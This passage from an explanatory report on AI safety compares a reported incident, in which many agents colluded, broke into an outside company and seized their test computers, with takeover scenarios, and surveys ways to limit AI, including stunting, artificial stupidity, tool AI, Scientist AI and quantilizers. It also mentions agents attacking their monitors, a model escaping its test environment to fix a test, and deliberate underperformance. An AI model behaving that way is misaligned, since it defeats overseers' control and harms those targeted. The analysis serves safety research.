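The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counts reported incidents of this kind. It found 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The rise is modest, given that companies were using more agents and journalists were paying much more attention to them.

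### A takeover in outline or a badly run test?

Christiano argues that the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents found one another, organised, broke into an outside company for information and then took control of the computers running their test. In his view, a takeover attempt would need the same skills and a more ambitious goal. He also thinks developers are already in an escalating conflict with their models.

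A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI gave a very large number of agents impossible tasks, rewarded persistence, switched off safeguards and failed to isolate the agents properly. Bonta makes roughly this argument in his lawsuit and blames a company culture that put growth before safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Each side has an interest in its answer, because OpenAI is easier to hold liable if it was careless than if the cause is a scientific problem nobody has solved.

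Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them took part in an attack that many had described as wrong. The explanation that they were chasing a score is compatible with Christiano's, because he expects takeover attempts to grow out of score-chasing. The two readings differ mainly over what happens next. If better isolation, tasks that can be completed and working monitors also prevent most such behaviour in more capable models, the incident was a damaging security failure. The cases from October count somewhat against this, because they happened during coding work and affected the monitors themselves.

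The published accounts of these incidents leave out several things that a takeover would involve:

- No group of agents set out to govern people or to gain power indefinitely. Even the agents that abandoned their own tasks were working to beat a test.
- None is known to have copied its own weights to outside computers and kept running there.
- None openly fought the people who were trying to stop it.
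- None kept control of a system after its owners had found out and responded.

The agents' lack of resistance is weaker evidence than it looks, because those that stopped on 12 July probably had no warning and so no chance to resist. The ones that Hugging Face locked out on 13 July had a little more opportunity. METR quotes one that considered creating new login details, found it lacked the access, and decided to wait. Another blamed the interruption on maintenance or heavy traffic and planned to wait for the service to recover. Neither seems to have realised that a person had shut it out.

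## How have machines been designed to be weaker than people?

Weaker bodies would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but people who fear a machine revolt often picture a robot. Engineers have spent decades learning to build robots that can work next to people without hurting them. Proposals for weakening a machine's mind are less developed, and many have never been implemented.

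### A robot that people could outrun

Elon Musk announced a humanoid robot, the Tesla Bot, at Tesla's AI Day in August 2021. Tesla had no prototype, so a performer in a robot costume danced on stage. *Human in Robot Costume Actually Good Metaphor for How Close Tesla Is* (Southwell, 2021) quotes Musk as saying that people would be able to "run away from it and most likely overpower it". He said that Tesla was setting these limits "on a mechanical level and a physical level", and that he hoped nobody would ever need them.

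According to New Atlas, Tesla's robot would stand about 5 feet 8 inches tall, weigh 125 pounds (57 kg) and have a top speed of about 5 miles per hour. Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, adds that it would carry 45 pounds and lift 150. At top speed it would need about 45 seconds to cover 100 metres, so most healthy adults could get away from it, though a small child or someone asleep could not. It is less clear whether they could overpower it. Many adults cannot lift 150 pounds, but a heavy person might be able to push over a 125-pound machine.

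Tesla now calls the robot Optimus and has yet to deliver one to an outside customer. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but their hands broke and their AI could not apply what it had learned to new tasks. The hands have 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 shows off a cleaner, factory-ready design*. The fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) says Musk also wants to be sure the robot won't wear out after a month. In December, Musk told shareholders to expect production at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese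 news report on the meeting.

Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along as Tesla. When Boston Dynamics presented the production version of its Atlas robot in January 2026, it said the machine could lift 50 kg (110 pounds), somewhat less than Musk had promised for the Tesla Bot.

Other companies have built humanoids that can outrun any person. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, beating Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. It won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time*. It averaged about 26 miles per hour in that race, five times the Tesla Bot's planned top speed. A year earlier, its time was 21.50 seconds. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot also ran a half-marathon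 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April, almost seven minutes faster than the human record.

The same robots are clumsy in other ways. Tiangong Ultra could not brake after the finish and ran into a padded wall. Its rival Lightning, made by the smartphone company Honor, collapsed and left on a stretcher, according to Gulf News' *Usain Bolt's 100m world record beaten*. Lightning had also crashed into a barricade near the end of the half-marathon and needed people to help it up, Smithsonian Magazine reports. *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (Popa, 2026) says that roboticists consider sprinting the easy part of their work.

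Musk's speed limit was therefore one company's design choice. Honor's engineers made the opposite choice when they lengthened Lightning's legs by 10 cm before the Games. The organisers also encouraged strength by adding weightlifting and tug-of-war.

### Force limits and pain

Factories traditionally kept robots behind fences. Robots that work beside people need other safeguards, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set out in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, ISO moved the main requirements into its general standard for industrial robots. In one approach, sensors track anyone nearby, and the robot slows and stops before it can reach them. Another allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press or hit.

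The force limits depend on the part of the body. If a robot traps someone against a surface, it may press with up to 140 newtons on the chest, 220 on the thigh and 65 on the face. (Holding up a 1 kg bag takes about 10 newtons.) For a brief knock, when the person can recoil, the limits for most of the body are twice as high. The specification also limits pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat plate pushing with the same force.

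The pressure limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed a small, blunt probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until the volunteers signalled pain. They measured pain because they could not ethically injure anyone, and pain usually starts well before injury. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the recorded values, so three-quarters of the readings were at or below it. Many people would therefore feel some pain from a robot that kept to the rules. Researchers at a Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg later studied knocks by swinging a pendulum at volunteers and raising its energy in small steps.

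To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers can treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for soft tissue. If all the energy of the collision goes into compressing it, the highest safe speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the spring, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 280 newtons for a brief knock. If the 57 kg Tesla Bot walked into someone's chest with its whole weight behind it, the reduced mass *μ* would be 23.5 kg and the highest safe speed would be about 0.37 metres per second, or less than 1 mile per hour. At 5 miles per hour the force would be about 1,700 newtons, six times the limit.

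The formula was meant for robot arms, and padding on the robot would reduce the force. Even so, a robot slow enough for a person to outrun could be much too fast to bump into safely. Cutting the power stops an arm bolted to the floor, but it may make a walking humanoid fall on someone. ISO has been working on a separate standard for robots that have to balance.

### Protection from accidents and from revolt

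Safety engineers mostly plan for a robot that hits someone by mistake. The motors in a collaborative arm can often push harder than safety limits allow, but sensors detect the contact and software stops the motors. This works well when a worker accidentally reaches into the wrong place, but less well if a person or an AI system can change the software.

A robot with motors too weak to hurt anyone would be safe even with hostile software, but it would be of little use in a warehouse. The Tesla Bot was planned to lift 150 pounds, which takes about 670 newtons, almost five times the limit the specification sets for a robot pressing on a person's chest. It could have stayed within that limit only by using less than its full strength, which depends on its sensors and software working as intended.

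*Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) sorts AI risks partly by whether people cause them on purpose or by mistake. A criminal taking over a household robot is a risk of the first kind, and physical weakness would help because the owner could push the robot away or leave. It would also help against a single robot that attacked its owner because of a flaw in its goals. The protection is limited in both cases, since even a weak robot can hold a knife or lock a door.

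Weak bodies are also a poor defence against takeover because most of the routes that researchers describe involve computers, money and people's dependence on machines. In *AI 2027*, the system waits until robots can run the economy, and for that they only need to be strong enough to do people's jobs. Tesla designed its production line in Fremont, California, to make a million robots a year. Even an adult who could overpower one of them could not overpower a thousand. If robots ran the power stations and farms, people could not easily do without them.

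### Bostrom's stunting

Nick Bostrom applied the idea of deliberate weakness to minds in *Superintelligence*. He called limiting a system's intellect or its access to information "stunting". A developer might run the system on slow hardware, give it little memory, or keep it ignorant of certain subjects. Bostrom grouped stunting with other ways of limiting what a system can do, such as isolating it from the outside world, and distinguished these from ways of giving it better goals.

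Bostrom also saw a dilemma in deciding how much to stunt a system. If it is stunted too little, it may be clever enough to find a way to make itself cleverer, but if it is stunted too much, it is just another piece of unintelligent software. He accepted that a severely stunted system would be safe, but pointed out that it would not stop somebody else from building a more capable one.

The dilemma is most serious when usefulness and danger come from the same ability. A system that can plan a company's research can probably also plan ways around the company's security. When they come from different abilities, a developer may be able to remove the dangerous one and keep the useful one. For example, a translation program does not need instructions for culturing a virus.

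In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether filtering training data could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They removed text about biological threats from the data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models given safeguards after training. But they could still use the dangerous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in a prompt.

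Bostrom expected ignorance to be an unreliable safeguard, because a superintelligence could work out a great deal from small clues, including clues in the design of its own program. The experiment shows that stunting can work for a particular body of knowledge, as long as the developer also controls what the model can look up. It does not test Bostrom's claim, because models of this size are far from superintelligent.

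### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) worked out a more complete plan for stunting. They wanted to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) no more capable than an average person. They use "artificial stupidity" to mean deliberately limiting a machine so that it does a task only as well as a human would.

Programmers have already built deliberate weaknesses into machines for reasons other than preventing a takeover. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Turing pointed out that a machine could give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, so it would need to make deliberate mistakes. Video game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that players have time to react. Google's Duplex assistant said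 "uh" on the phone to sound more natural.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that writing down the limits of human thinking and programming them into a machine would be at least as hard as building a machine that passes the Turing test. Anyone who could specify which questions a person can answer in a given time, and what the answers would probably be, could use that specification to pass the test. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore propose rough upper limits, starting with the hardware.

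They first propose limiting storage. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 5,000 connections each, so at one bit per connection it could hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. They consider this far too high a limit for a machine, which might store information more efficiently. They suggest that about 10 megabytes might be enough for general intelligence and call anything over 10 gigabytes unsafe. (The paper writes "Mb" and "Gb" and mixes up bits and bytes, but its comparison with the size of Wikipedia implies bytes.) The lower figure comes from Turing, who wrote in 1950 that a memory of 10⁷ bits was practicable. He meant that engineers could already build one, not that it would be enough for general intelligence.

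The limit on working memory is stricter. Since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, the machine would have a small short-term memory with two or three pointers to items in its long-term memory. It would also retrieve those items more slowly than a person, although Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit nobody has a clear estimate of how fast people retrieve memories.

Next, they would slow down the machine's decisions. Under Hick's law, a finding from psychology, the time a person takes to choose rises in proportion to the information in the choice, which is log₂ *n* bits for *n* equally likely options. A delay of 0.15 seconds per bit would add 0.15 seconds to a choice between two options and about 1.5 seconds to a choice among 1,000. A delay like this would stop one machine from outpacing its operator, but a company could still run 10,000 slow machines at once.

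Trazzi and Yampolskiy are more doubtful about limits on raw speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer chip may run through two billion cycles, but the brain does vastly more in parallel. A chip that ran at the brain's pace would probably be too slow to think in real time. Limiting a machine to as many operations per second as the brain would instead be too loose. The paper cites Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. As a rule of thumb, a network needs two operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, it could produce about six million tokens a second, while a person speaks two or three words. Trazzi and Yampolskiy foresaw this difficulty, writing that limiting operations would not be sufficient because a machine's methods might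 be much more efficient than the brain's.

### Rules and biases in the software

A limit on hardware is useless if the machine can rent more computers or rewrite itself. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would therefore forbid it to change its own code, either with a built-in rule or by encrypting the code. They argued that a machine of human intelligence would lack the extraordinary powers of persuasion needed to talk someone into changing it.

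This reply is unconvincing because ordinary people regularly talk employees into giving up passwords, and the UK AI Security Institute has recorded models attempting the same kind of manipulation. The argument is also circular, because the ban on changing code is supposed to keep the machine at human level, which is in turn supposed to protect the ban.

The plan's most unusual part is a list of 14 human biases that might make the machine safer. The planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things will take, would spoil any plan for a takeover. Functional fixedness, seeing only the usual use of an object, would prevent hacking. The bandwagon effect would lead the machine to adopt its group's values, and authority bias would make it prefer conventional opinions to extreme ones. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave well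 even when nobody was.

Humans have all of these biases, yet they have organised coups and broken into computers. The planning fallacy more often delays projects than prevents them. Biases can also make a machine more dangerous, depending on who or what it interacts with. During the attack on Hugging Face, something like authority bias or the bandwagon effect had this effect on one agent, when another agent's "GO" was enough to overcome its objections. Trazzi and Yampolskiy do warn that developers should add biases cautiously because some lead to irrational behaviour.

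They also worried that a machine might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". To detect this, they proposed letting supervisors see what the machine is computing and keep logs that it cannot erase. They suggested that the machine might not know anyone was observing it. This is in tension with the spotlight effect, which works by making the machine believe that many people are watching it.

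The paper ends with four limitations of its plan. First, the plan covers only machines that imitate the brain with neural networks, and assumes that this approach will be the first to succeed. Second, preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and might conflict with keeping a machine open to correction. Third, a machine this heavily constrained might not be able to have general intelligence. Fourth, the design cannot lead to a safe superintelligence.

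The third limitation is half of Bostrom's dilemma, and the fourth resembles his complaint that stunting leaves the larger problem unsolved. Someone who never wants a superintelligence can accept the fourth. The third is more damaging, because a plan for a safe general intelligence fails if the limits that make it safe also stop it from being general. In 2020 Yampolskiy still treated the idea as a serious option. Aliman and colleagues presented artificial stupidity as one of two approaches to AI safety with different long-term solutions.

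### What fits into ten gigabytes

The storage limit is the easiest part of the plan to check against real models. A model's parameters take up most of its storage. With 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and 8 bits to the byte, a model needs

8 × 10⁹ × 4 / 8 = 4 × 10⁹ bytes, or 4 gigabytes.

The real file is slightly larger, but still less than half the maximum Trazzi and Yampolskiy considered safe. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, this takes about 130 kilobytes per token at the usual precision, or 4.3 gigabytes for about 33,000 tokens. The file and working memory together take up less than 10 gigabytes.

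A model of this size can hold a conversation, translate, summarise documents and write short programs, and in 2026 anyone can run one on an ordinary laptop. Some are also very good at mathematics. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model that it had trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. DeepSeek reported that the model scored 76% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, most of whom solve fewer than half of the problems. This score was not for a 4-bit version, and compressing a model usually makes it somewhat worse. Problems from well-known contests can also end up in training data. Still, most adults could not solve many of these problems.

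Small models do poorly elsewhere, knowing fewer facts than large ones, inventing more, and losing track of long tasks more easily. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably have failed to get past Hugging Face's defences. So while the calculation shows that the limit fails at Trazzi and Yampolskiy's goal of keeping a machine from exceeding an average person, it doesn't prove that a dangerous system fits under the limit.

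Their reason for choosing 10 gigabytes has not held up well either. English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes as compressed text, and they argued that a machine with permanent access to it would in a sense be superintelligent. But a person with a copy of Wikipedia on their phone isn't a superintelligence. A model also doesn't have to store the articles word for word. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and that 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. They based this on models trained on artificial data repeated many times, so real models probably hold less. Their estimate still held at 8 bits per parameter, which would make a 7-billion-parameter model 7 gigabytes in size.

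A much lower limit would constrain a machine. Ten megabytes, the size that Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought might be enough for general intelligence, would hold 20 million parameters at 4 bits each. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li trained models of roughly this size, with fewer than 10 million parameters, on simple stories that used the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. The models learned to write coherent stories of several paragraphs. Such a model poses no risk of takeover, but it is also too weak for work such as running a server.

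Models go from writing nursery stories to solving competition mathematics somewhere between 10 megabytes and 10 gigabytes in size. A regulator could set a limit within that range, but the abilities it allowed would depend on how developers trained and compressed their models. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, which would break a 10-gigabyte limit. Its owner could comply by compressing it to 4 bits per parameter, and it would lose only a little of its ability. A model can also do more with the same storage by reasoning for longer or looking up facts on the internet.

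Trazzi and Yampolskiy meant to limit working memory as well as storage. Their working-memory limit of three 64-bit pointers is 24 bytes, while Llama uses about 130,000 bytes for a single token. No current language model could work under that limit, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy did not demonstrate another kind of general intelligence that could.

People cap resources because they can count them. A storage limit sets an upper bound on what a machine can do, but a regulator has to find that bound by testing the best models that fit under the limit, and repeat the tests as training methods improve. Capping ability directly would avoid having to guess how much ability a given amount of storage allows, but it would depend on tests that cover the dangerous abilities and on models that don't deliberately underperform. Developers can also leave a model's abilities alone and restrict what it may do with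 them.

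## Can an able machine be kept to a limited role?

Owners who restrict a clever machine's role can keep the intelligence they paid for. Narayanan and Kapoor want organisations and regulators to impose the restriction by withholding power from capable systems. Other researchers would rather build the restriction into the machine by making it unable to act on its own, confining it to one kind of work, or limiting how hard it pursues a goal.

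### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) traces the most acute dangers to a system that combines three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (the breadth of tasks it can take on) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). He wrote in March 2025 that only humans had all three at a high level. A machine that matched top experts on all three could replace people altogether, and he wants governments to stop anyone from building one.

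His examples of safer systems each lack at least one property:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | Low | High | High |

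Aguirre calls such systems "tool AI" if people can control them. In "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he compares tools to a chainsaw and full AGI to a pet tiger. He doesn't claim that tools are harmless, and one with two of the properties would still take a lot of effort to manage.

Aguirre would push companies towards tools by making developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable. They would pay for any harm, even if nobody could show they had been careless. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. He would back this up with limits on computation.

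He also says that the developer of a tool that acts by itself should be able to give the probability that it will exceed its limits and a reason to believe that number, as engineers do for aircraft parts. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the program off. Programmers can prove such things about short programs, but nobody can yet do it for a large neural network.

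The three properties come in degrees, which makes the boundary hard to enforce. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company although they fell well short of top experts at most human work. Aguirre asks for "enormous care" with systems that approach full AGI, but the attack suggests that this care needs to start before systems get that close.

### Advice without action

The best-known argument for a machine that only gives advice comes from Karnofsky (2012). Holden Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and had been assessing the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He criticised its researchers for assuming that a very intelligent machine would be an agent. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, his post became the most-upvoted article ever on the website Less Wrong.

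His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver can accept it, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps does not have the goal of getting the car anywhere, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one line in a program. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the action and its likely consequences to a person. A programmer can choose to build the tool wherever the calculation can be separated from the step that follows it. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software allowed this separation and that AGI probably would too.

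A company that ran its servers this way would have an engineer install the updates the tool recommended. If the tool needed more data, it would output a request and the reason for it. Karnofsky added that people could stop reviewing some of these steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. Doing so is sensible engineering, but it could also turn the tool into an agent without the company deciding to make one.

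The explanation is a weak point. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most, or make a plan look as attractive as possible. People also check a tool's work less as they come to trust it. If the engineer runs the tool's 4,000 lines of code without reading them, her approval adds very little protection.

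A tool might recommend that its owner give it more power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, and that the tool itself is one of the most useful. The best plan may well be to let the machine do the work. The machine could give this advice without any hidden ambition, and the advice might even be correct.

Like Karnofsky's tools, early chatbots wrote an answer and stopped. Programmers then turned them into agents by adding scaffolding, which in his terms replaced the step that explains an action with one that executes it. The separation between these steps, which he relied on for safety, is real, but it makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent as well as an agent into a tool.

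### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described "comprehensive AI services", in which people get the benefits of general intelligence from a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. Each service delivers a particular result using a fixed budget and a fixed amount of time, and none would need a goal that lasted beyond its task. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, a second test their strength and a third estimate their cost. People would then choose a plan.

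Drexler did not expect this to slow progress. Some services would develop other services, so AI research could become largely automatic and very fast. In Good's intelligence explosion, a machine designs its own successor, but in Drexler's version the improvements go into a growing stock of products, and no particular system becomes more powerful by making them.

One worry is that the services might join forces. Drexler argued that developers could prevent this by building them differently, training them on different data and restricting what they could tell one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did join forces, but nearly all of them ran on the same model and they had found a way to communicate. OpenAI had met few of Drexler's conditions, so the attack shows how important those conditions are but doesn't show that they would fail.

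Drexler also never claimed that AI services would make agents disappear. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". In a market with many AI services, anyone who wanted to build an agent would be able to buy planning, persuasion and hacking and combine them. Drexler hoped that other people could use the same market to defend themselves.

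### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident reply.

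An ordinary chatbot learns to imitate what people write, but a Scientist AI would treat a sentence on a web page as something a person wrote, perhaps because it is true and perhaps for another reason. If a politician says a bridge is safe, the system should consider both the condition of the bridge and the politician's reasons for saying so. Because nobody would reward it for pleasing users, it would have less incentive to flatter or deceive them.

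Bengio wants to use the system for scientific research, to study whether anyone could build a safe superintelligent agent, and as a guardrail for existing agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if the estimate was too high.

A system that judges whether actions are safe should consider several theories, because the most probable one can miss a danger. Suppose one theory has a 99% probability and predicts that an action is harmless, while another has a 1% probability and predicts certain disaster. A system that used only the more probable theory would allow the action. Averaging over both gives a 1% chance of disaster, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and others studied a more cautious rule that looks for plausible theories under which the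 action would be harmful. Such a rule can protect people only if the machine considers a theory that is approximately correct. The exact calculation is also impossible for anything as complicated as the real world, so a neural network would have to approximate it.

Someone could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to make money and then carrying out the answer. The predictor's designers would have to control who could ask it questions and what other software it was connected to. But unlike Karnofsky's tool, the guardrail doesn't have to replace agents, because a company could add it as a check on the ones it uses.

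In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. It began with about $30 million from donors, including the Future of Life Institute. By early 2026 it had published theory and research plans but had not released a working Scientist AI for outsiders to test. The case for the design therefore still rests on argument, while researchers have years of experimental evidence on how ordinary agents behave.

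### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". He meant systems that far exceed people at particular problems but still serve them, with limited scope and autonomy. Medicine and clean energy were among the first areas he named. He acknowledged that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer for how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe.

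His main medical example was MAI-DxO, which Microsoft had presented that June. It has a language model play several doctors, who suggest tests, question one another's diagnoses and track costs. Microsoft tried it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The best version diagnosed 85.5% correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20% on the cases they attempted. The comparison favours the machine, because the doctors could not use the search engines, textbooks or colleagues they would consult at work.

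MAI-DxO is very capable but only diagnoses illness, so it looks like one of Aguirre's safer combinations. Its best-scoring version ran on OpenAI's o3, a general model that can also write software. Microsoft limited the system to diagnosis through the instructions and software it put around the model. Those limits are useful, but anyone who can change the software can remove them.

Some of Microsoft's later models are specialised. In April 2026 it offered customers MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, and models that generate voices and images. Microsoft also sells agents, and in the same month as Suleyman's announcement it introduced Agent 365, a product for managing the many agents it expects companies to use. Suleyman told Bloomberg that December that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. Humanist superintelligence is so far mainly a commitment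 of this kind, and Microsoft has not published a technical method for enforcing it.

### A limit on effort

A machine can also be dangerous if it always searches for the highest-scoring plan. It will pick an extreme plan over a sensible one even if the extreme plan scores only slightly better, and errors in the score make this more likely. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a machine that chooses a very good plan instead of searching for the best one.

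A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a careful employee might take. It ranks these actions by how well they should achieve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. A smaller *q* makes it more effective and less cautious.

Write *γ*(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution. The actions that survive the cut have a total probability of *q*, so the machine divides by *q* to make their probabilities add up to 1. It therefore takes any action with a probability of at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

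expected harm ≤ Σ *h*(*a*)*γ*(*a*) / *q* = *H* / *q*,

where *H* is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The bound holds for every possible measure of harm, including ones nobody thought to tell the machine about.

If an action from the trusted distribution has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster (*H* = 0.001) and *q* = 0.01, the machine's chance of causing one is at most 0.001/0.01, or 10%.

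Suppose an employee is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, ten of which are disastrous. A machine picks at random from the 100 plans that score best. If all ten disastrous plans are among them, the machine has a 10% chance of picking one. If disastrous plans are no more likely than others to score well, the chance is about 0.1%, the same as for the employee. A machine that always picks the top-scoring plan is certain to cause a disaster if that plan is disastrous.

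The guarantee becomes useless when *q* is no larger than *H*. At *q* = 0.001, the machine picks from the best ten plans, and these might be exactly the ten disastrous ones. The bound on the probability of a disaster is then 1, which no probability can exceed anyway. Making *q* smaller pushes the bound above 1.

Even a bound of 10% is too weak for a machine that makes many decisions. If each decision has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in ten decisions is 65%. Keeping the total risk below 10% over 1,000 decisions with *q* = 0.01 would require that no more than one in a million actions from the trusted distribution cause a disaster, and it would be difficult to show that any employee is that safe.

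Safety also conflicts with originality. If a person would think of a brilliant plan only once in a million attempts, the machine needs a *q* of about a millionth to find it reliably, and the bound on harm is then a million times the original harm. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to doing ordinary work unusually well. The trusted distribution may also stop being trustworthy, because an action that is harmless when one employee takes it could crash a market when 10,000 machines take it at once.

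Developers already use a similar method when they have a model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 100 answers makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely as before, the same bound as for *q* = 0.01. But reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model towards high scores, has no such limit. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to give up some of the performance that this training brings.

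### Why people turn tools into agents

In an essay first published in 2016, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a person's approval takes half the time needed to make a trade. However fast the trading program becomes, the firm can't trade more than twice as quickly while it keeps the person, and rivals who remove the person will beat it. Gwern says profitable trading firms can't keep many people in the process, which makes failures hard to stop. In 2012 one such firm, Knight Capital, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes when its software malfunctioned.

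People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, and later they picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent. A system that chooses which examples to study, what to look up and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives data. AlphaGo became as good as a professional by predicting the moves in human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can do whatever a tool can do, since it can choose to only answer the question, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument is about performance and doesn't show that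 the agent will hold back when that is safer.

Events since 2025 mostly support the economic half. Aguirre wrote that general AI had stayed tool-like largely because it wasn't competent enough to be trusted with complicated actions. He pointed out that a 20-step task needs 97% reliability at each step to succeed about half the time, and that at 99.5% it succeeds nine times in ten. Small improvements in reliability can therefore turn an irritating agent into one worth paying for.

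Companies started selling agents as soon as they worked tolerably well. OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser, in January 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code, a programming agent, the next month, and by the end of the year its revenue was running at $1 billion a year. In a McKinsey survey in mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding their use of agents, and another 39% said they were experimenting with them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says AI companies build agents because their users want them.

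The evidence for the other half is more mixed. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at mathematics and science, as Gwern would have predicted, but many of these models can still work as tools that only answer questions. A developer could let a system act during training and then forbid it to act in use. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this would work. They argue that training an AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, and mention that OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. If they are right, a machine trained as an agent would be poorly suited to use as a tool.

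Gwern also expected human oversight to wear away, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found some evidence of this. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, but a person would react too slowly to stop a machine that can do irreversible damage in a second.

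### Can tools compete?

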